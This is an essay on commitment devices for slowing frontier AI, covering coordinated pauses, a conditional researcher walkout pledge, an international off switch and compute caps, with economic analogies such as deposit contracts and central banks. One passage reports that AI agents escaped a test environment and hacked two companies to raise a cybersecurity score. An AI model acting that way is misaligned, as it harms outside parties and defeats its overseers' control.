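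Under the scheme, a company loses less by being honest. A company with a three-month lead that stops alone for six months ends up three months behind, but it keeps its lead if its rival stops too. It loses income either way, so a company close to a profitable launch would still be tempted to test its model leniently.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to do so. A single auditor might test every company's models and notify all the developers when a model fails, or the law might require both the tests and the pause. Without special arrangements, nobody would check that companies had tested or paused, so they suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to see documents and interview staff.

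They leave open how dangerous a result has to be and which models count as similar, and a company that wanted to keep working could dispute either point. Companies that jointly hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, even if their motive is safety. Passing news of a dangerous result through an auditor might avoid some of the difficulty.

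An incident in July 2026 came close to the situation coordinated pausing was designed for. OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved and locked it away. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy, at which the company has promised to halt development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. Under coordinated pausing, its competitors would also have had to stop work on similar models,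 but they had signed no such agreement.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

Employees could try to bind themselves even if their companies will not. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading laboratory signed. The suggested laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but work only on safety. A website would publish the number of signers at each company, with the companies' names disguised, and would keep the signers' names secret unless every company reached the threshold.

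Suppose *N* is 100 and the other six companies already have enough signers. A researcher at the seventh thinks a general walkout would be worth 30, but she would lose 10 in pay and career risk by walking out. If she walked out alone, she would lose the 10 and change nothing. The table gives her payoffs under the pledge.

| Other signers at her company | If she does not sign | If she signs |
|---|---|---|
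| 98 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 99 | 0 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| 100 or more | 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |

The top row shows that signing is safe if too few people join, because she keeps her job and her name stays secret. In the middle row, she has a reason to sign because she might be the person who makes the walkout happen.

But in the bottom row, she does better if the others walk out without her. She gains by signing only if her chance of being the hundredth signer is more than half the chance that a hundred others sign anyway. A public count ought to help, since a researcher who saw 99 would know that her signature was decisive. But the proposal disguises the companies' names, so she might not know whether the 99 were her own colleagues. The table probably exaggerates the temptation to stay out, because a larger walkout would slow the work more and its members would be harder to sack.

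Once the walkout begins, each participant has a reason to go back. If 700 people have stopped work and each contributes equally, one person's return reduces the value of the walkout by about 0.04 and spares her a loss of up to 10. The site will have published her name, so returning would embarrass her, but the embarrassment would have to be almost as bad for her as a loss of 10 to keep her out. The pledge removes the danger of going first but does not solve the problem of time inconsistency.

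The requirement that every company take part is also hard to meet. If each of the seven has an independent 80% chance of finding 100 signers, the chance that all seven do is 21%. If the chance is only 10% at each of the two Chinese companies, where researchers may face more government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing their jobs, the overall chance falls to 0.3%. Leaving those two out would raise it to 33%, but they could then continue while the others stopped.

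A company might even exploit the pledge. It could encourage 100 loyal employees to sign, wait for its rivals' researchers to walk out, and keep its own people at work. The site could confirm that the signers worked at the company, but not that they intended to keep the pledge.

Secrecy is also imperfect, since according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. If there is a 2% chance that a leak gets the researcher fired, a loss of 10, signing has an expected loss of 0.2 even if the threshold is never met. She would then need at least a 1% chance of being decisive to justify signing. The danger is greater for foreign researchers on American work visas, who may have only 60 days to find a new employer.

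The author proposed starting with a survey to see whether anyone would sign, but did not plan to run the project. Delay weakens the idea, because researchers can slow the work only while companies need them. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The petition did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It also did not ask the signers to stop work themselves, so it is evidence of widespread concern but only weak evidence that many of them would walk out.

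### An off switch in international hands

Governments could build the means to stop AI development before agreeing to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours this approach and proposes an "Off Switch", a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements for restricting dangerous AI work around the world, which could then support an international halt. Governments that disagree about the present danger could still agree to build the switch, much as companies that disagree about it can accept an if-then commitment.

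*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes what states would need to do to halt the development of superintelligence. They would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips and verify how they were used. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

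A limit on the number of calculations used in training is useful because large training runs need many chips. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. A thousand chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, while twenty would take about four years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large groups of chips. But if better algorithms cut the calculations needed by two thirds each year, after three years about 37 chips could do in 29 days what had taken a thousand. Inspectors would have to lower the limit and watch much smaller groups. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that progress in AI could make it less effective.

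Somebody also has to decide when to use the switch. Suppose three governments hold it, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 5% chance each year of demanding a halt without good reason. If their judgements are independent, the voting rule has these effects:

| Who must agree to a halt | Chance of stopping a real emergency | Chance of a needless halt each year |
|---|---|---|
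| Any one government | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

A rule that lets two out of three governments declare an emergency is a less reasonable compromise than it looks, because governments in a race would not judge independently. The leader would be slow to see an emergency that required it to stop, and the others might be quick to see one. If only two powers matter, the rule has no middle option, and either each can halt the other's work at will or each can veto a halt.

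### How far rivals had gone by late 2026

In 2026 AI companies became much more willing to say that they should slow down together. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July Altman said that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, urged the companies to negotiate a verifiable "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework".

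Amodei proposed a three-step plan later that month. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one a company can take without anyone else's cooperation, and Anthropic has started working with evaluators. The evaluators could make later promises between companies easier to check.

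Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan in September. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A pause that holds everyone in place suits the leader best, so companies that are behind may want terms that let them catch up. Altman and Musk's approval did not commit them to any terms.

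Amodei also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, three years after Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as an obstacle. The White House Accord does not commit any of its six signatories to stop if the others stop.

Some proposals would begin with national law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests regulating American companies first and extending the rules abroad later. It argues that this would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, moving first would cost the United States less of its lead than supporters of the race assume. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models, and Axios reports that China's openly available models are closing the gap.

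Governments have made less progress. Scher and colleagues wrote in July that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. In September, during a state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it but argued that the United States should keep its controls on exports to China. The hotline could help prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Either country could also use it to warn that a new model had proved dangerous, but the other would not be obliged to pause.

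## How do the devices compare, and whom does each require us to trust?

Economists have tested commitment devices for saving money and quitting smoking in trials with volunteers, which nobody can do with a Doomsday Machine or an international halt to AI. Governments have also spent decades limiting their own choices through central banks and constitutions. People usually survive breaking these commitments, so there is a record of how often they do it.

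### Deposit contracts

In a deposit contract, people put their own money at risk to hold themselves to a plan. A mild version only locks the money away. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one in 2003–04 with Green Bank, a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount the client had chosen. The account paid only ordinary interest, yet 202 people (28%) opened one. Some may have wanted to protect the money from relatives more than from themselves. After a year, savings in the group chosen for the offer had grown by 411 pesos more than in a control group, a difference of about $8, or roughly four fifths of what clients had held at the start.

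Much of this gain came from a minority. Half of the accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who chose a target amount, six reached it within the year. The bank had also sent marketers to a third group to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. The commitment group's average gain over that group was not statistically significant, though members of the commitment group were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings.

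Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. The bank returned the deposits of those who passed and gave the rest to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed it, and 66% of the signers failed the test and lost their deposits. About 4% of those offered the contract therefore signed and passed. This was still a good result for an anti-smoking programme. In a surprise test a year after the offer, people who had received it were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which roughly one in ten had quit.

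In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered Filipino savers an account that let them set their own penalty for missing regular deposits. Of those offered the account, 27% took it, and 55% of the takers defaulted, losing about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the account was opened, which is hard to attribute to bad luck. John suspects that these savers knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it. Someone who expects a temptation worth 120 pesos might set a penalty of 150. If the temptation turns out to be worth 200, she gives in anyway and is 150 pesos worse off than if she had never signed. People who understood their weakness better tended to decline the account or choose larger penalties.

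Branch and Mosenkis's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* cites John's review of similar trials, which found that often more than half of the signers fail. The exception was a group of workers in India who chose a daily output target and took a pay cut if they missed it. They met their targets 97% of the time, apparently because they set low targets and used them to stop themselves from going home early. A company that promises to keep up a safety practice it already follows is in a similar position, while one that promises to halt its most profitable project is more like a smoker trying to quit.

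When people are asked to commit also seems to matter. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, offered American smokers up to $300 for quitting and using support services. In one group, 26 of 59 people agreed at the start to put those future earnings at risk to stay off cigarettes. In another group, asked only after the money was due, none of the six eligible people agreed. This pattern is what time inconsistency predicts, but six people are too few to show much, and the trial found no detectable effect on quitting.

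Signing a commitment contract may not show that the signer wanted to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues found that about half of the people who signed contracts to go to the gym more often also signed contracts to go less often. They estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

### Central banks

A government that promises low inflation faces the same temptation as the smoker. Suppose its loss is the square of the inflation rate, minus eight times any inflation that people did not expect, because surprise inflation briefly raises output. If people believe a promise of 0%, the government does best by breaking it and choosing 4%, which turns a loss of 0 into a gain of 16. But people foresee this and expect 4%, so there is no surprise, and the government ends up with 4% inflation and a loss of 16.

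The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. If the banker gives surprise inflation a weight of 4 instead of 8, inflation settles at 2% and the public's loss falls to 4. Keeping the promise takes no willpower because it suits the banker's own preferences.

*Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, by Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, covers 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. It finds that laws making central banks more independent slowed money growth and brought inflation closer to official targets in democracies, but not in autocracies. The full benefit took about ten years and was modest. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), an average reform raised credibility, measured by how closely inflation matched its target, by 6% after a decade.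 Jung works for the European Central Bank, which has a stake in the answer. *Long run inflation central bank independence matters*, by Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, also finds much larger effects on inflation in the long run than in the short run, though the two studies share an author.

A government can undermine a central bank's independence without changing the law, by replacing the governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks and used news reports to judge which were politically motivated. In countries where most changes were political, people's long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above target, and where such changes were the norm, more than two points above. Scores for legal independence showed no such relationship.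 When a political appointee also held unorthodox views, long-term expectations rose by between half a point and one point within two years. Economic growth also picked up for a while, which helps explain why governments make these appointments.

Sorting the cases took judgement, and political changes were concentrated in a few countries, so those governments have a large influence on the result. The result also seems to conflict with Jung and colleagues, who found no significant link between the turnover of governors and inflation. But turnover includes ordinary retirements, and Bolhuis and colleagues cite earlier work in which only early removals and replacement by the government's allies raised inflation.

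India shows that a government can replace its central bank governor by breaking a custom rather than a law. For two decades, every governor had received a two-year extension after a first term of three years, though no statute guaranteed it. Raghuram Rajan left in 2016 after three years, following weeks of public attacks.

Governments sometimes change the law itself. Jung and colleagues count 76 countries that reduced their central bank's legal independence at some point, 15 of them sharply. Most recent reforms have increased independence. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites figures showing 35 increases and seven reductions since 2016. Central banks have had time to recover from such setbacks, but a commitment that took ten years to become credible would be of little use in a race to build a dangerous technology.

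### Do constitutions bind the people who write them?

In the 1970s, Elster treated a constitution as a society's version of Ulysses' ropes. By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound*, he had come to doubt the comparison, because Ulysses bound himself, while the framers of a constitution mostly bind other people, such as political opponents, later majorities and future generations. Elster took this point from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics try only to bind others.

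The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred anyone from amending that clause in the meantime. The clause was a bargain between states, and the people who suffered most from it had no say. A treaty that halted AI development would have a far better purpose, but it would also restrict people who never agreed to it, and they might see no reason of their own to comply.

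Elster also asked who enforces a commitment. Ulysses had a crew who could not hear the Sirens, but a society has nobody outside it to do this, because its judges, soldiers and officials belong to it and face the same temptations. A constitution can still slow people down by requiring them to win several votes or wait for an election. But if enough of the people who run a country's institutions want to ignore a clause, they can. The people who write a constitution also aren't always wiser than their successors, since societies tend to write constitutions after wars and revolutions, when people are angry.

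### The devices side by side

In the table, a device works if it achieves its purpose. It misfires if it acts when it should not or fails when someone is relying on it.

| Device | What binds the actor | Can outsiders check it? | How it can be undone | Cost if it works | Cost if it misfires | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with stated odds | A chance device that acts on its own result | Only if the draw is public | Ignoring the result or drawing again | Little, since no draw takes place | Punishment after a mistake or accident | The device's builder and operator |
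| Uncontrolled risk | Danger that neither side can switch off | Poorly, because nobody knows the odds | One side backs down | A period of shared danger | A war that neither side wanted | Both sides' leaders and junior officers |
| Automatic retaliation | Sensors linked to weapons | Only as far as the owner allows | Switching it off before the trigger | Construction, and a standing risk of accident | Mass killing by mistake | Engineers, and whoever switches it on |
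| Sealed orders | An officer's duty | No | A new letter, or disobedience | Almost nothing | A wrongful launch, or a threat nobody believes | The author and the officer |
| Lottery over a project | A rule fixed before the draw | The draw, yes; obedience, less easily | Disputing the result | Sometimes a good project | A safe project ends or a dangerous one goes on | The source of the random numbers, and the laboratory |
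| Company promise | Reputation and internal rules | Partly | The board rewrites it | Lost income and perhaps a lost lead | A needless halt, or none when it matters | Managers, directors and evaluators |
| Conditional pledge | Other people's pledges | The count, but not the signers' sincerity | Signers go back to work | Lost income for every signer | Some stop while others carry on | Whoever keeps the list, and the other signers |
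| Law | Fines, inspections and courts | Largely | Repeal, amendment or lax enforcement | Compliance and slower work | A bad rule binds everybody | Legislators, regulators, judges and their successors |
| Deposit contract | The signer's own money | Yes, with a test or a bank record | An emergency clause, or giving up the money | Going without the money for a time | The money is lost and the goal missed | The bank and the tester |

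The table gives no overall ranking, because some of the devices that bind most firmly would also have the worst consequences if they went wrong. Sealed orders impose the least burden when they work, but outsiders can learn almost nothing about them. Law is easier to inspect than most of the other devices, and a new majority can repeal it.

### Where the trust goes

Each device replaces some trust in the person making the commitment with trust in somebody else: a builder, a keeper, a verifier, a court or a successor. John, for example, framed the penalty for default as a gift to charity because many of the savers distrusted banks. If the bank that ran the scheme had kept the money, it would have profited from every default.

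Dafoe and colleagues sort commitment devices into reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. Reputation works only if an audience remembers and cares. Delegation depends on the agent, contracts depend on a court, and hardware depends on the people who made it.

Even an honest owner may not know that the hardware is faulty. The makers of Green Bank's urine strips said the strips detected about 97% of smokers, but in the bank's own pilot, on people who had just said they smoked, they caught a much smaller share. Some smokers may have got their deposits back as a result. The strips were easy to check, since the bank could ask people in the street. Nobody can check a retaliation system that way, because the test would require a real nuclear attack.

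A keeper holds whatever the actor must not reach. Most of the Philippine savers bought a locked cash box that only the bank could unlock, though anyone could have broken it open. A keeper might also accept a better offer, as the third party in Schelling's house sale might. A verifier who works inside an AI company knows only what the company shows them.

Courts have a different weakness in that they must be stronger than whoever they judge. A Philippine bank can confiscate a smoker's deposit with little difficulty, but no court could impose a similar penalty on a state that had gained a decisive advantage from AI.

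Power can also change the person who made a commitment so much that they are in effect a successor. No official has ever held as much power as such an advantage might bring, and Patell and Guest warn that a rival may therefore assume the worst.

Moving trust to someone else is worthwhile if they have less to gain from a breach. A central banker does not face re-election, and a charity that receives forfeited deposits does not run the nicotine test. By this standard, a company that decides whether it has crossed its own danger threshold has hardly moved the trust at all.

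Adding trustees also adds ways to fail. Suppose a device depends on a builder, a keeper, a verifier and a successor, each 95% likely to do their job. If their failures are independent, the device has about an 81% chance of working. Adding a second verifier who catches everything the first one misses raises that chance only to about 86%, because the device still depends on the other three.

### How to leave a commitment that was a mistake

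A commitment strict enough to block bad excuses also blocks good reasons for breaking it. Ashraf and colleagues dealt with this by letting savers withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area, if they produced a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. They were safe to include because an outsider issues each document and because a death in the family has nothing to do with wanting to spend one's savings. A laboratory's claim that its alarm was false is much harder to judge, because the evidence comes from the laboratory itself and appears exactly when stopping has become expensive.

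**Expiry dates** limit how long a mistake can last. The slave-trade clause protected the trade only until 1808, and Congress banned it from 1 January that year, as soon as it could. But good commitments expire too. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a commitment has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. An actor who means to cheat can also wait for the commitment to expire, as they could with property held in escrow until a set date.

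Britain attaches the expiry date to the exception instead. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury therefore has to act publicly to break the commitment, which returns by default when the order lapses. A law that halted a kind of AI training could work the same way, with permits to resume that expired unless somebody renewed them.

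**Supermajority exits** make a commitment harder, but not impossible, to leave. Suppose a laboratory has halted a project after an alarm, and nine directors can vote to restart it. Each has an 80% chance of voting to restart if the alarm was false and, because of pressure from investors, a 40% chance if it was genuine.

| Votes needed to restart | False alarms corrected | Dangerous projects restarted |
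|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 27% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 0.4% |

Requiring seven votes looks sensible if the directors decide independently, as the table assumes. If one chief executive appointed all nine and they always vote together, 40% of dangerous projects restart under any of these rules. Norway's parliament can adopt a constitutional amendment only by a two-thirds vote, and only after an election has followed the proposal. The delay gives different people a say, but it would be far too slow for an error that has to be corrected within a week.

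**Outside review** lets people who did not make the commitment judge whether something has gone wrong. Reviewers can also be wrong, or too close to the people they review, so someone has to be able to hold them to account. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that openness is not enough and that it should be possible to sanction a central bank that misses the goals in its mandate. That is reasonable, but a government can also use this power to threaten a governor who is meeting those goals. The danger is smaller if the grounds for punishment are few and written down beforehand, and if a body that gains nothing from low interest rates decides whether they have been met.

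The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets each member review its own case for leaving. A state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice period gives other states time to object, but they cannot block the withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The clause probably helped to persuade cautious governments to join, and without it a determined government might have stayed in the treaty and cheated.

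A commitment device can make it easier to stop an action than to start or resume it. Retaliation launched by mistake can't be taken back, so one person should be able to cancel it and several should have to agree to it. A project halted by mistake can usually recover, which is a reason to let one inspector stop the work and require many votes to restart it. This gives a lot of power to a single inspector, who might be careless or paid by a rival. A halt can also do lasting harm if a less careful competitor overtakes the project in the meantime. In that case, whether restarting should be hard depends on whether the competitor has had to stop too.
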